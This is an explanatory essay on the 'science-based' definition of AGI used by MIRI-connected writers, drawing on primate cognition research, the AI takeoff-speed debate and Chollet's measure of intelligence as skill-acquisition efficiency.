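# Defining AGI by the ability to learn, do science and threaten humanity

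## What the definition says and who uses it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an artificial intelligence that can work in a wide range of fields, as people can, instead of doing one job. People who use the term agree on little else. Companies, psychologists, computer scientists and forecasters set different thresholds for AGI, and depending on the threshold, it already exists, will exist within a few years, or is decades away.

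Some writers on the dangers of AI use "AGI" to mean, roughly, a machine that can learn new fields and do science as humans do, and that could in this way gain enough power over the world to endanger humanity. Many of them are connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, or with the discussion site LessWrong. Their usage can be called the science-based definition. It combines three statements by different people, who stress different parts of it.

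Arguments about when AGI will arrive show most clearly why its definition matters. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), who both worry that AGI could kill everyone, debated at length how soon it will come. Partway through, they discovered that they meant different things by the word. Demski applied "AGI" to the chatbots of the day, which he thought were already quite general, so by his usage AGI had arrived. He kept "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for dangerous future systems that can do almost anything better than humans. Benson-Tilsen objected that half of their argument was about whether current systems have general intelligence at all, and that calling them AGI assumed the answer. He suggested "LP25" instead, for the learning programs of 2025. Demski agreed, but kept using ASI for the later systems.

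Demski used the term as he did because the "general" in AGI marks a contrast with narrow systems, which can do only one task or family of tasks, such as chess engines, programs that look for particular things in X-rays, and the software that optimises Uber's ride-sharing. He argued that if one placed every AI system ever made on a line from narrow to general, there would be a very large gap between large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind ChatGPT) and everything else. Benson-Tilsen did not deny that these models do a great many tasks, but he was asking about the ability to come up with ideas in what he calls an originary way. This means arriving at an idea oneself instead of copying it, even if somebody else had it first.

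Demski and Benson-Tilsen still disagreed about dates after they had sorted out their terms. Demski first put the probability of the dangerous kind of system, whatever it is called, at 50 or 60 percent by about 2030, then lowered it to about 30 percent. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of OpenAI and similar companies would lead to such a system by 2030 at under 4 percent. So a good part of their disagreement was about the world rather than the meaning of words. But when one person can say that AGI is already here and the other has given a median date of around 2075, a listener who hears only the dates can't tell how large that part is.

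The term is just as ambiguous among people who build and sell AI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term more strictly, to mean the full range of human cognitive ability, according to NDTV's *Every Tech Bro Loves His Movable AGI Goalpost* (2026).

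### A kind of learning

The oldest of the three statements is Arbital's *Artificial General Intelligence*. Arbital was an online encyclopedia project, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote most of its pages on AI. The entry is undated but was written around 2016, well before ChatGPT. It defines an AGI as a machine with some form of the "significantly more generally applicable" intelligence that sets humans apart from chimpanzees.

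In the illustration, bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People also drive cars and do algebra, although their ancestors met nothing like either and evolution has not had time to adapt the brain to them. Instead, the brain has a way of learning that works across a very wide range of fields. An AGI would have the same property, and could master domains that it "had no inkling of when it was switched on".

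Under this definition, general intelligence is whatever explains why one species has learned thousands of things that its nearest relatives have not. People can use the term without a theory of how the brain does this, and nobody has a complete one.

General intelligence in this sense is also a matter of degree. The human brain is better suited to some fields than to others. People learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, even though, according to Arbital, calculus is objectively the much easier problem. Still, the brain is general enough that people have worked out special relativity and engineered skyscrapers without being born able to do either.

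Being general is also different from being as capable as a human. Besides their general ability, people have specialised abilities that evolved for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another. A machine might lack all of these and still learn new domains in the relevant way, which would make it a general intelligence that performed worse than a person overall. Nobody has yet observed such a mind, but the definition allows for one, so "AGI" and "human-level AI" are not interchangeable here.

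The entry does not mention danger, but Arbital files it under a heading for abilities advanced enough that people would have to start worrying about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

### An ability to do science

By 2023 it had become harder to say which machines the Arbital wording excluded. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year, and Demski, in the debate with Benson-Tilsen, roughly compares it to an undergraduate in all the majors at once. A system like that covers a tremendous variety of domains. One could say that it had learned them or that it had absorbed what people wrote about them, and the phrase "general intelligence" doesn't distinguish between the two.

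Rob Bensinger responded to this the following month in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). His starting definition is close to Arbital's. By general intelligence he usually means "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." (category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics), even though our ancestors were never selected for their ability to do either. He concedes that GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions, so he uses the narrower term "STEM-level AGI" (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). "STEM-level" describes how general the system is, and he expects such systems to be good at things outside STEM as well.

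In a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger defines a STEM-level AGI more exactly, as one with "the basic mental machinery" needed to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. A system could have this machinery without knowing physics, just as many clever people can't solve physics problems because they have never studied the subject. It could therefore fail a physics exam and still qualify, or presumably pass one without qualifying if it had the answers from elsewhere.

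He also dates the invention of STEM-level AGI to the first moment when a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year, so the invention can come before any such system exists. He usually calls STEM-level AGI "early" if somebody builds it in the five years after that moment.

Bensinger's contrasting example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. He calls it a very impressive reasoner, but its hypothesis space, the set of possibilities it can consider, contains only sequences of Go positions, while a scientist has to consider sequences of states of the physical universe. He again allows for degrees, saying that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, is more general than AlphaGo and that human brains are not perfectly general either.

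Bensinger concludes from five premises that early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill all humans. The danger is not part of the definition of "STEM-level AGI", so someone could accept the term, expect such machines soon, and think they will be harmless.

### An effect and the route to it

Benson-Tilsen makes danger part of his definition. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (July 2023) defines AGI as something that has "very large effects on the world (e.g., it kills everyone)" in the same sort of way that humanity has had its own.

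It begins with a mind learning ways to find things out, which Benson-Tilsen calls "figure-outers". In human history these would include counting, writing, proof and the controlled experiment, along with many habits of thought that have no name. He thinks most of these habits are never written down. In the debate with Demski, he gives the example of mathematicians, who publish the finished result but leave out the false starts and abandoned half-ideas.

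These means then lead to a great many discoveries, such as mechanics, chemistry and the germ theory of disease. The quantity matters because discoveries build on each other. Bensinger likewise writes that having all the sciences at once is much more powerful than the sum of what each would do alone, because one insight can open the way to dozens that depended on it, and people can found whole new fields.

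Finally, the accumulated knowledge makes it possible to build powerful artifacts, which, as Benson-Tilsen puts it, "move many atoms into very specific arrangements". Microchips, vaccines and nuclear weapons are all arrangements of matter that would never have come about by chance, and that nobody could have made without many earlier discoveries. Humanity came to dominate the planet through such objects.

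Effect and route are separate requirements, and Benson-Tilsen gives an example that meets only the first. A fairly narrow program only searches through configurations of atoms, and it finds a way to do atomically precise manufacturing, the construction of objects atom by atom. He regards this as both an existential threat and a possible existential win. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, and a tool for building almost anything could plausibly cause either or help prevent it. Because the program never learned how to find things out, he classes it as transformative AI but not AGI. Transformative AI is any AI whose effects on the world match or exceed those of the industrial revolution, whether or not the system is general.

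A practical drawback of defining AGI by its catastrophic effects is that applying the definition means waiting for those effects. Commenters on the post pressed Benson-Tilsen to name things that an AGI could do but that he did not expect AI to do soon. He named three: coming up unaided with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science unaided, and matching the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He later thought that he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times. He offered the list somewhat reluctantly, because he expected people to find ways to satisfy its literal wording while missing the point. In a later comment he wrote that he still basically held the views in the post.

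### Where the statements come apart

For most purposes the three descriptions pick out the same imagined machine. They differ on cases at the edge.

Suppose a machine could learn any language, craft or game, including ones its makers had never heard of, but could never learn to work as a physicist. It would satisfy the Arbital wording, or come very close. It would not be a STEM-level AGI, and it could not get far along Benson-Tilsen's route.

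Suppose a machine could do all the hard sciences as well as people do, but its owners kept it locked away checking proofs. Arbital's definition and Bensinger's both cover it, since both concern what a machine can do. Benson-Tilsen's wording is less clear, because it refers to effects, and this machine has hardly any. The natural reading is that the capacity for such effects is enough, in which case the machine still counts if it could have large effects once let out.

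The atom-searching program meets none of the three definitions, but it may be as dangerous as anything that meets them. So even the definition that includes danger does not cover every dangerous AI.

### The parts of the definition

Put together, the statements give a definition with five parts, which depend on one another roughly in this order.

1. The comparison with chimpanzees. Humans have some capacity that their nearest relatives lack or have much less of, and it accounts for most of what humans have achieved. The definition assumes that this capacity is sufficiently unified for a machine to have it or lack it.

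2. The learning condition. The machine must be able to acquire domains that nobody built into it. Much turns on whether training on human writing counts as learning in this sense, or whether the machine has to go on forming new concepts afterwards.

3. The difference between a specialist tool and its inventor. A narrow system can far surpass people at its task and still be something that a general intelligence had to think of and build.

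4. The science condition. The machine must be able to reason about the hard sciences as humans do, which requires some account of how much science, and how independently done, is enough.

5. The existential-risk condition. The machine's discoveries must be capable of giving it enough power to threaten humanity. For Benson-Tilsen this belongs to the meaning of the word, while for Bensinger it is a prediction about machines that one can identify without it.

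## What the comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows

The science-based definition explains general intelligence by comparing humans with chimpanzees, so it relies on an argument about why the two species differ.

1. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives. Their lines separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have broadly the same layout.
2. Humans do physics and build rockets. Chimpanzees do nothing remotely like either.
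3. Evolution never selected anyone for doing physics. Our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering, and none of them left more children by understanding orbits.
4. So the ability to do physics is a side effect of something that evolved for other reasons. The same goes for algebra, driving and thousands of other skills, which suggests that whatever evolved is useful across a very wide range of fields.
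5. Because the two species are so similar and separated so recently, the biological change behind this ability was fairly modest.

Arbital illustrates the inference to a broad ability by comparing bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams, with humans, who can combine the two ideas into a honeycombed dam. If people needed a separate instinct for everything they do, as bees do for building hives, thousands of instincts would have had to evolve.

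This reasoning shows that whatever caused the difference between humans and chimpanzees has broad effects, but not that it was a single thing. Several fairly narrow changes could together have made people able to learn almost anything. The claim that the change was modest matters mostly for predicting AI progress, since it suggests that a small improvement might also take a machine from nearly useless to brilliant.

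### How close the relatives are

According to Arbital's entry on AGI, humans share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large.

The DNA figure depends heavily on how one counts. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published nearly gap-free genomes of six ape species, including the chimpanzee. Earlier versions had left out the most repetitive and changeable stretches. With those included, the apes differed more than previous estimates had suggested, and between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome either failed to line up in the comparisons or did not match piece for piece. This range covers comparisons across apes, and part of it reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, so it should not be read as the distance between humans and chimpanzees. Gaps in the alignment covered 5 to 15 times as much DNA as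 differences in single letters did, much as two editions of a book can have nearly the same wording in their shared chapters while one has long appendices that the other lacks.

Counting genes makes the species look much closer. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the new ape genomes contain counterparts to at least 99 percent of human genes, with slightly more than 1,000 genes gained, duplicated or lost compared with humans. Researchers link some of the genes that only humans have to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

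The figure "95 percent" means little without a definition of what it counts. Even a better figure wouldn't help the argument much, because the share of DNA that differs is a poor guide to how much abilities differ. A few genes active in the growing brain could matter more than millions of letters of repetitive DNA.

Time is probably a better measure for this purpose. Yoo and colleagues estimate that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, or about 220,000 to 250,000 generations at 25 years each. This limits how much complicated new machinery could have evolved through selection but leaves room for many small changes.

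The figure for brain size is better supported. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) also describes human brains as roughly three times larger than those of the great apes, and rough estimates of the number of neurons give about the same ratio. Whether this counts as "only" three times is partly a matter of taste. Brain tissue uses an enormous amount of energy, so tripling it greatly increases the energy a species needs. But the change was modest in that it evolved quickly and mostly with genes that chimpanzees also have.

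### What small children do better than apes

Perhaps the simplest explanation of the difference is that humans have more neurons and therefore do every kind of thinking better. They remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. Herrmann and colleagues call this the general intelligence hypothesis. They instead favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and working out what they think. Children then use these skills to learn everything else their group knows, from language to mathematics.

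If humans are better at thinking in general, children too young for school should outperform apes by about the same amount on every sort of task. If the human advantage begins with social learning, these children should do much better than apes on social tasks and about as well on tasks that involve only objects.

To find out, Herrmann and colleagues gave one set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and had grown up in close contact with the people who fed and cared for them. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten of the tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities is larger, and choosing a tool that works. The remaining six were about dealing with others. The table gives the share of correct responses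 overall and for some of the tasks.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to get a reward that is out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
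| Understanding what someone tried and failed to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and the chimpanzees scored the same overall on physical tasks, but each group was better at some of them. The chimpanzees were far better with the stick. On social tasks, the children got about twice as many right as either ape species, and the gap was widest when participants had to copy a solution. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the general intelligence hypothesis.

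That conclusion is less of a problem for the science-based definition than it sounds, because "general intelligence" has two meanings here. The experimenters were testing whether humans have generally better memory, learning and perception. The definition uses the phrase for whatever lets humans master so many fields, and an exceptional talent for learning from others might be all or a large part of that ability. The experiment therefore offers a possible basis for the ability, one that seems more specialised than the name suggests.

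The result also calls for caution because the children did better than the apes on the three physical tasks that required them to work out a cause before acting, such as using a noise to infer where a reward was. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be much closer to an aptitude for science. They suspect that it evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later, but the tests can't establish the order.

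Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average. If children of two and a half already match them on physical tasks, it is hard to tell how much of the later human lead comes from culture and how much from further brain growth.

The tests may also be too coarse. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same set to 18 macaques and baboons and found the monkeys did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. All these animals may really be about equally clever, but a test on which monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees score alike might also miss real differences in how well humans and chimpanzees reason about objects.

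Social learning and individual cleverness are also not cleanly separate. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared members of both species living in similar conditions in zoos and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. One explanation is that a species with more chances to learn from others gains more from being good at learning, and that selection then also improves what its members can do alone. If so, evolution may have strengthened both abilities together in humans, and there may be no clear answer to which one explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

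### Skills that no individual could invent

Learning from others is most useful when knowledge accumulates. Cumulative culture is knowledge that grows over generations because each one learns from the last and adds to it. Researchers often compare it to a ratchet, which moves forward but doesn't slip back. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* sets out a stricter version of the idea, in which the process must eventually produce behaviour that no person could have invented alone.

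Experiments have reproduced the accumulation of improvements on a small scale. Participants make a paper aeroplane, a basket or a stone tool, then pass what they have learned to the next person in a chain. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of such experiments, reports that improvements are more likely to accumulate when participants can teach or talk, and when groups are larger. This is evidence that language partly explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees, though language would help little if people had nothing worth passing on. The review also reports that designs can improve even when nobody in the chain understands why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. So a group can accumulate good technology without doing much that resembles science.

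Many researchers long thought that only humans could learn from others what they could not have invented themselves. On this view, a chimpanzee that seems to copy a neighbour's technique mostly reinvents it, and the neighbour only draws its attention to the right place or object. Two experiments from March 2024 tested this idea.

In the first, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024, *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*) placed a puzzle box in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball into a hole in the drawer, and push the drawer back. In three months, with about 75 balls lying around the box, none of the 66 chimpanzees solved it. The experimenters then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her.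 Over the next two months, 14 more chimpanzees learned to do it.

All 14 had seen at least nine successful attempts before they succeeded themselves, and chimpanzees that had watched more attempts learned faster. But watching was not enough for most of the chimpanzees. One female, Rachel, succeeded after nine observations, while another, Renate, never succeeded despite 406. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open whether the learners copied the whole technique or learned something simpler, such as which objects mattered and where they went.

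The other experiment was similar but used bumblebees. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a small box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days or 72 hours over 24 days, and never opened one. Even training a demonstrator took about two days, because the bees would not touch the blue tab until the experimenters put a temporary reward under it. But when 15 untrained bees each foraged alongside a demonstrator, 5 learned to open the box, although they never received a reward for the first step.

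These results make it hard to argue that only humans can learn skills they could not invent. They are weaker evidence that animals have cumulative culture in the demanding sense. In both experiments, people invented the skill, since they designed the box and trained the demonstrators. The animals completed one step of accumulation, and the experimenters did not show any of them adding an improvement and passing it on. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes the evidence for cumulative culture in animals as "limited, circumstantial and contested".

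In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why human culture has been so successful. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives two of their examples. Humpback whale songs change, spread between groups and become more complex, and chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions. After considering seven other explanations, Morgan and Feldman single out the range of human culture, which they call open-ended. Animal traditions can improve, but only within a limited set of possibilities, while human traditions apparently have no such limit.

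In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, the anthropologist Eli Elster illustrates the difference using chimpanzees that crack nuts with stones. By trying different stones and watching each other, they could gradually discover which kind works best, but eventually they would reach the limit of what a hand-held stone can do. Tying the stone to a stick would take them past that limit, but as far as anyone knows, chimpanzees can't see the advantage of doing so. People did, and they could then use handles in other activities too, on axes, spears and paintbrushes.

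Open-endedness is the explanation closest to the science-based definition, which also emphasises fields that nobody prepared the learner for. But it partly restates the fact it is meant to explain, which is that human culture extends to almost everything. Elster concedes that researchers can't yet say how to measure open-endedness or what in human minds produces it. The example of the handle suggests that it depends on individual thought as well as transmission, because somebody had to notice a general principle and apply it elsewhere.

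### One human without the others

If so much of what humans can do comes from other humans, it is less clear what the comparison implies for a single machine. Would a healthy child do science if she grew up with enough food and shelter but without any human culture? She would still have the whole biological difference between humans and chimpanzees.

Herrmann and colleagues hypothesize that such a child would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills of any kind. They did not observe this, and nobody could ethically run the experiment. But the child surely could not do science, because it would have no numerals, no writing and nobody else's measurements to start from. Bridges and colleagues remark that no human being could split the atom from scratch in one lifetime, or even think of trying without centuries of earlier work.

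Culture without the human brain doesn't produce scientists either. The apes in the 2007 experiment had lived among people for years, but they didn't learn to do science. Science takes both the brain and the upbringing, so it can't be credited to either alone.

A definition of AGI must therefore say what the machine may start with. No human could meet a standard that required doing science without any help from existing knowledge. It is more reasonable to require that a system with access to what people already know can learn it and add to it, which is roughly what we ask of a doctoral student. Bensinger's phrase "the basic mental machinery" for the hard sciences fits this requirement well.

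Benson-Tilsen sets a different standard when he compares the effects of AGI with those of humanity, which no individual has had. A single system could meet this standard only by doing the work of a large part of a civilisation, or by running as many copies that share their findings. A thousand such copies would look more like a research field than a researcher, and it isn't obvious whether they count as one AGI or many. This matters for judging whether a given system qualifies as AGI, though it may not matter for judging danger.

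Machines that learn from human writing complicate the comparison further, because they start with more recorded culture than any person could read. When one answers a chemistry question, part of the credit belongs to the chemists, just as it does when a student answers. The useful comparison is therefore with people who have had access to the same books. Some of them add a great deal to what they read, but most add very little, so absorbing a culture can't be the whole ability that the definition is meant to capture.

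### Why evolution might be a poor guide to AI progress

Yudkowsky and others have also used the comparison to predict how AI will develop. Brains evolved for hundreds of millions of years while producing almost no technology, and then one line of apes came to build cities and spacecraft within a few million years. If general intelligence appeared that abruptly in evolution, it may do so in machines as well, with little sign of it in the systems that come just before.

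Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Christiano expects a comparatively gradual takeoff, though still extremely fast by ordinary standards, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

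He argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, because designing tools, doing experiments and building up knowledge over generations have little to do with what helps a chimpanzee survive. If so, there could have been simple changes to the chimpanzee brain that would have greatly improved these abilities, but nothing to bring the changes about. Once circumstances changed and the abilities became useful for survival, evolution could produce these improvements in quick succession, which looks like a leap from outside.

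Christiano adds that evolution favours traits that help an individual have offspring now, even if some other trait would let its descendants take over the planet. Accumulating knowledge greatly benefits a group of humans over many generations, but an individual gains little by passing on what they know.

Engineers, unlike evolution, try to make their systems useful and keep checking whether they are. They would notice a simple change that made an AI much better at research, and adopt it early. That would leave few easy improvements to cause a sudden jump later, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. Christiano accepts that something like the evolutionary pattern often happens during the training of an individual system, but he doubts that it happens to the field as a whole.

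Richard Ngo examines this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focuses on the ability to accumulate culture because an early form of culture is easier to imagine than an early form of science. He splits Christiano's case into two claims, both of which it needs. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gives the first about a 50 percent chance of being true and the second about 30 percent, but warns that both are hard to pin down. If the claims were independent, which Ngo doesn't say, the chance of both being true would be 15 percent.

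Ngo came to doubt the claim about animals by asking why no other species developed culture like ours. He thinks chimpanzees have fairly good social skills and general cognitive skills, such as memory, but seriously lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. No other animal has even a primitive language, although parrots can form words perfectly well.

Ngo gives a 45 percent probability to the explanation most favorable to Christiano's view, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills in such species. The first steps towards language might not benefit an individual, because speaking is useless without a listener and listeners risk being lied to. But Ngo notes that other kinds of cooperation overcame similar obstacles by starting among close relatives.

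He gives 40 percent to the possibility that culture simply isn't very useful to an animal below a certain level of ability. He draws on work by Lewis and Laland on how the accuracy of copying affects the survival of a skill. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The expected number of attempts, including the failed one, is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Small gains in accuracy therefore make a skill last much longer. If culture works like this, steady improvement in the underlying abilities could produce an abrupt rise in what a species achieves, even if selection favored the right abilities all along, and the same might be true of AI.

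The remaining 15 percent goes to the idea that cultural skills were too complex for such animals to acquire without first developing other skills. That would also favour sudden progress, because a skill that had been out of reach could become easy once the animals had the skills it depended on.

Ngo is even less convinced that engineers will avoid evolution's oversights. He suspects that nobody would have predicted how much difference cultural learning would make before seeing an example of it. AI researchers have a record of missing things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field dismissed neural networks, which later came to dominate it.

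Christiano could answer that in other technologies, finding an overlooked idea has rarely led to a sudden jump. Ngo replies that in AI, unlike in most technologies, an automatic training process does much of the designing. Researchers don't understand in detail what this process produces, so they may easily miss an important idea. They may also be unable to specify what they want, and end up training systems on whatever tasks are easiest to measure in the hope that the skills will carry over. The training could then neglect an ability for much the same reason that evolution did. The computing power available for AI also keeps growing, so an idea that multiplies the value of that power makes for a bigger jump if it is found later.

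One reader defended Christiano in a comment headed *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, arguing that engineers and evolution optimise for different things. Evolution selected for an individual's immediate fitness, which culture did little to improve, while engineers aim for usefulness, which culture improves a great deal. Christiano's argument therefore doesn't require engineers to be better at optimising than evolution is. This is a fair reading of Christiano, and it answers Ngo's point that people overlook things. It is a weaker answer to the worry that people can't always train systems on what they actually want.

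Yudkowsky answered Christiano in written comments on the essay in September 2021. He agreed that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence, but drew almost the opposite lesson. Building a nuclear power plant requires mastery of many fields that none of our ancestors had encountered, and no animal could have evolved a separate skill for each. Yet brains that evolved for tasks like making hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for all of them. If evolution produced such a powerful ability without selecting for it, the ability may not be very hard to reach, and a system that reaches it may gain many skills at once.

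He conceded that progress should look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality. AI systems at the time could already do a wider range of things than an animal with a comparably simple brain, though he thought they did them rather shallowly. But he didn't think this justified a confident forecast that something almost as general as a human, and correspondingly useful, must come first.

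The exchange leaves both sides with less than they wanted. 

Christiano gives a good reason not to predict AI progress from the speed of human evolution: the jump may have come from abilities that evolution had neglected. This removes one argument for a sudden jump in AI, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth. Ngo calls Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and says that writing his post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

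Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further than Christiano and rejects the analogy altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities start to grow much faster than training alone could improve them, as human abilities outpaced genetic evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on almost none of what they learn through their genes. Culture let humans get around this obstacle, which could explain much of the acceleration in their abilities. AI developers never faced the obstacle in that form, since they can copy everything a trained system has learned into the next one.

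### Two uses of the comparison

The definition can hold even if the forecast is wrong. People could once point to birds to explain what they meant by flight without believing that aircraft would develop as fast as birds had evolved. Similarly, one can use humans and chimpanzees to identify an ability to master unfamiliar fields and remain undecided about how quickly machines will acquire it. Someone who accepts everything Christiano says about selection can still use the Arbital definition.

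Anyone who uses the comparison to predict a sudden jump has to assume that machines will gain the ability much as our ancestors did, and so far they haven't. Language evolved late, in an animal that could already climb, forage and live in groups, whereas language models acquired it without any of those abilities. There may never be a machine that resembles a chimpanzee in most respects and is one small improvement away from resembling a human.

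Humans can both learn what others know and add to it, so we don't have to separate these abilities when comparing humans with chimpanzees. But a machine might be far better than a chimpanzee at learning what others know and hardly better at adding to it. Whether such a machine meets the definition of general intelligence depends on what "learning a new field" means, which the comparison with chimpanzees can't settle.

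## What it means for a system to learn

According to Arbital, an AGI can master domains it had no information about when it started running. This requires the ability to gain new skills, so a list of a machine's existing skills won't show whether it meets the requirement.

Having a skill, acquiring one from little experience, and forming a concept that nobody supplied are different achievements, and people who disagree about whether AI systems learn often have different ones in mind. For example, someone who plays a card game well may have played it for thirty years or picked it up in the past hour by watching a few hands. She could play equally well either way, but if she learned the game in an hour, she will probably do well at other games too. She may also have come up with an idea that nobody taught her, such as working out what the other players hold from the cards they avoid playing.

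The phrase "switched on" could refer to the start of a language model's training or to its release. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, and then usually leave the weights fixed while people use it. The model had no knowledge before training and has since learned law, chemistry and French, so counting from the start of training, it has mastered more domains than any human. But it already had much more than an inkling of all of these on the day of its release, so counting from that day, it would have to show that it can learn something else.

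In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen considers both a trained language model alone and the model together with its training program. He thinks the trained model has a tiny amount of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, which psychologists contrast with crystallised intelligence, or stored knowledge. He thinks the model and training program together have somewhat more, but still not much.

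### Counting what a skill cost

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the speed of learning central to his definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His complaint about ordinary tests is that developers can buy a high score. With unlimited training data, or enough knowledge written in by hand, a program can become excellent at almost any single task and remain useless at everything else. He therefore proposed to divide what a system achieves by what it was given. Leaving out how much one values each task and how likely each course of training is, his formula comes to this:

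intelligence = average over tasks of (*S* × *G*) / (*P* + *E*)

*S* is skill, the average score that the system reaches on fresh examples of a task.

*G* is generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that remains to be worked out, given everything the system knew at the start and the simplest method that handles all the practice examples perfectly. If that method works just as well on the test, *G* is zero, and the task adds nothing to the total however well the system does.

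*P* is prior knowledge, the share of a good solution the system had before it began to practise. *E* is experience, the useful information it received during practice. Information counts towards *E* only until the system has learned it, so if a slow learner needs to see the same thing many times, each repetition adds to *E*.

Chollet illustrates the last point with a fast learner that absorbs enough in ten steps and a slow learner that needs another 90. In an example with invented numbers, both systems play the same 100 rounds of an unfamiliar game, and the last 90 rounds only repeat the content of the first ten. Each round offers 4 percent of a good solution to a system that hasn't yet absorbed that content. Both systems start out knowing 10 percent of the solution, have to work out half of it themselves, and end with a skill of 0.8. The table adds a third system, whose makers built in nearly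 the whole solution.

| System | *S* | *G* | *P* | *E* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Slow learner | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Built for the game | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 |

The fast learner, the slow learner and the specialist would tie in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is about eight times as intelligent as the slow one and almost twenty times as intelligent as the specialist.

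Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and there is no general method for finding that program. The formula is more useful as a guide to comparing systems. Chollet recommends giving people and machines the same tasks and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill that both can attain. He says both should also start with similar knowledge, and suggests using what humans are born with, according to one theory in developmental psychology: an expectation that the world contains lasting objects, that some of them pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and simple geometry. He notes that other primates largely share this knowledge. If he is right, it can't explain much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

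One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet claims little more than that, since he presents his definition as useful rather than as the only true one.

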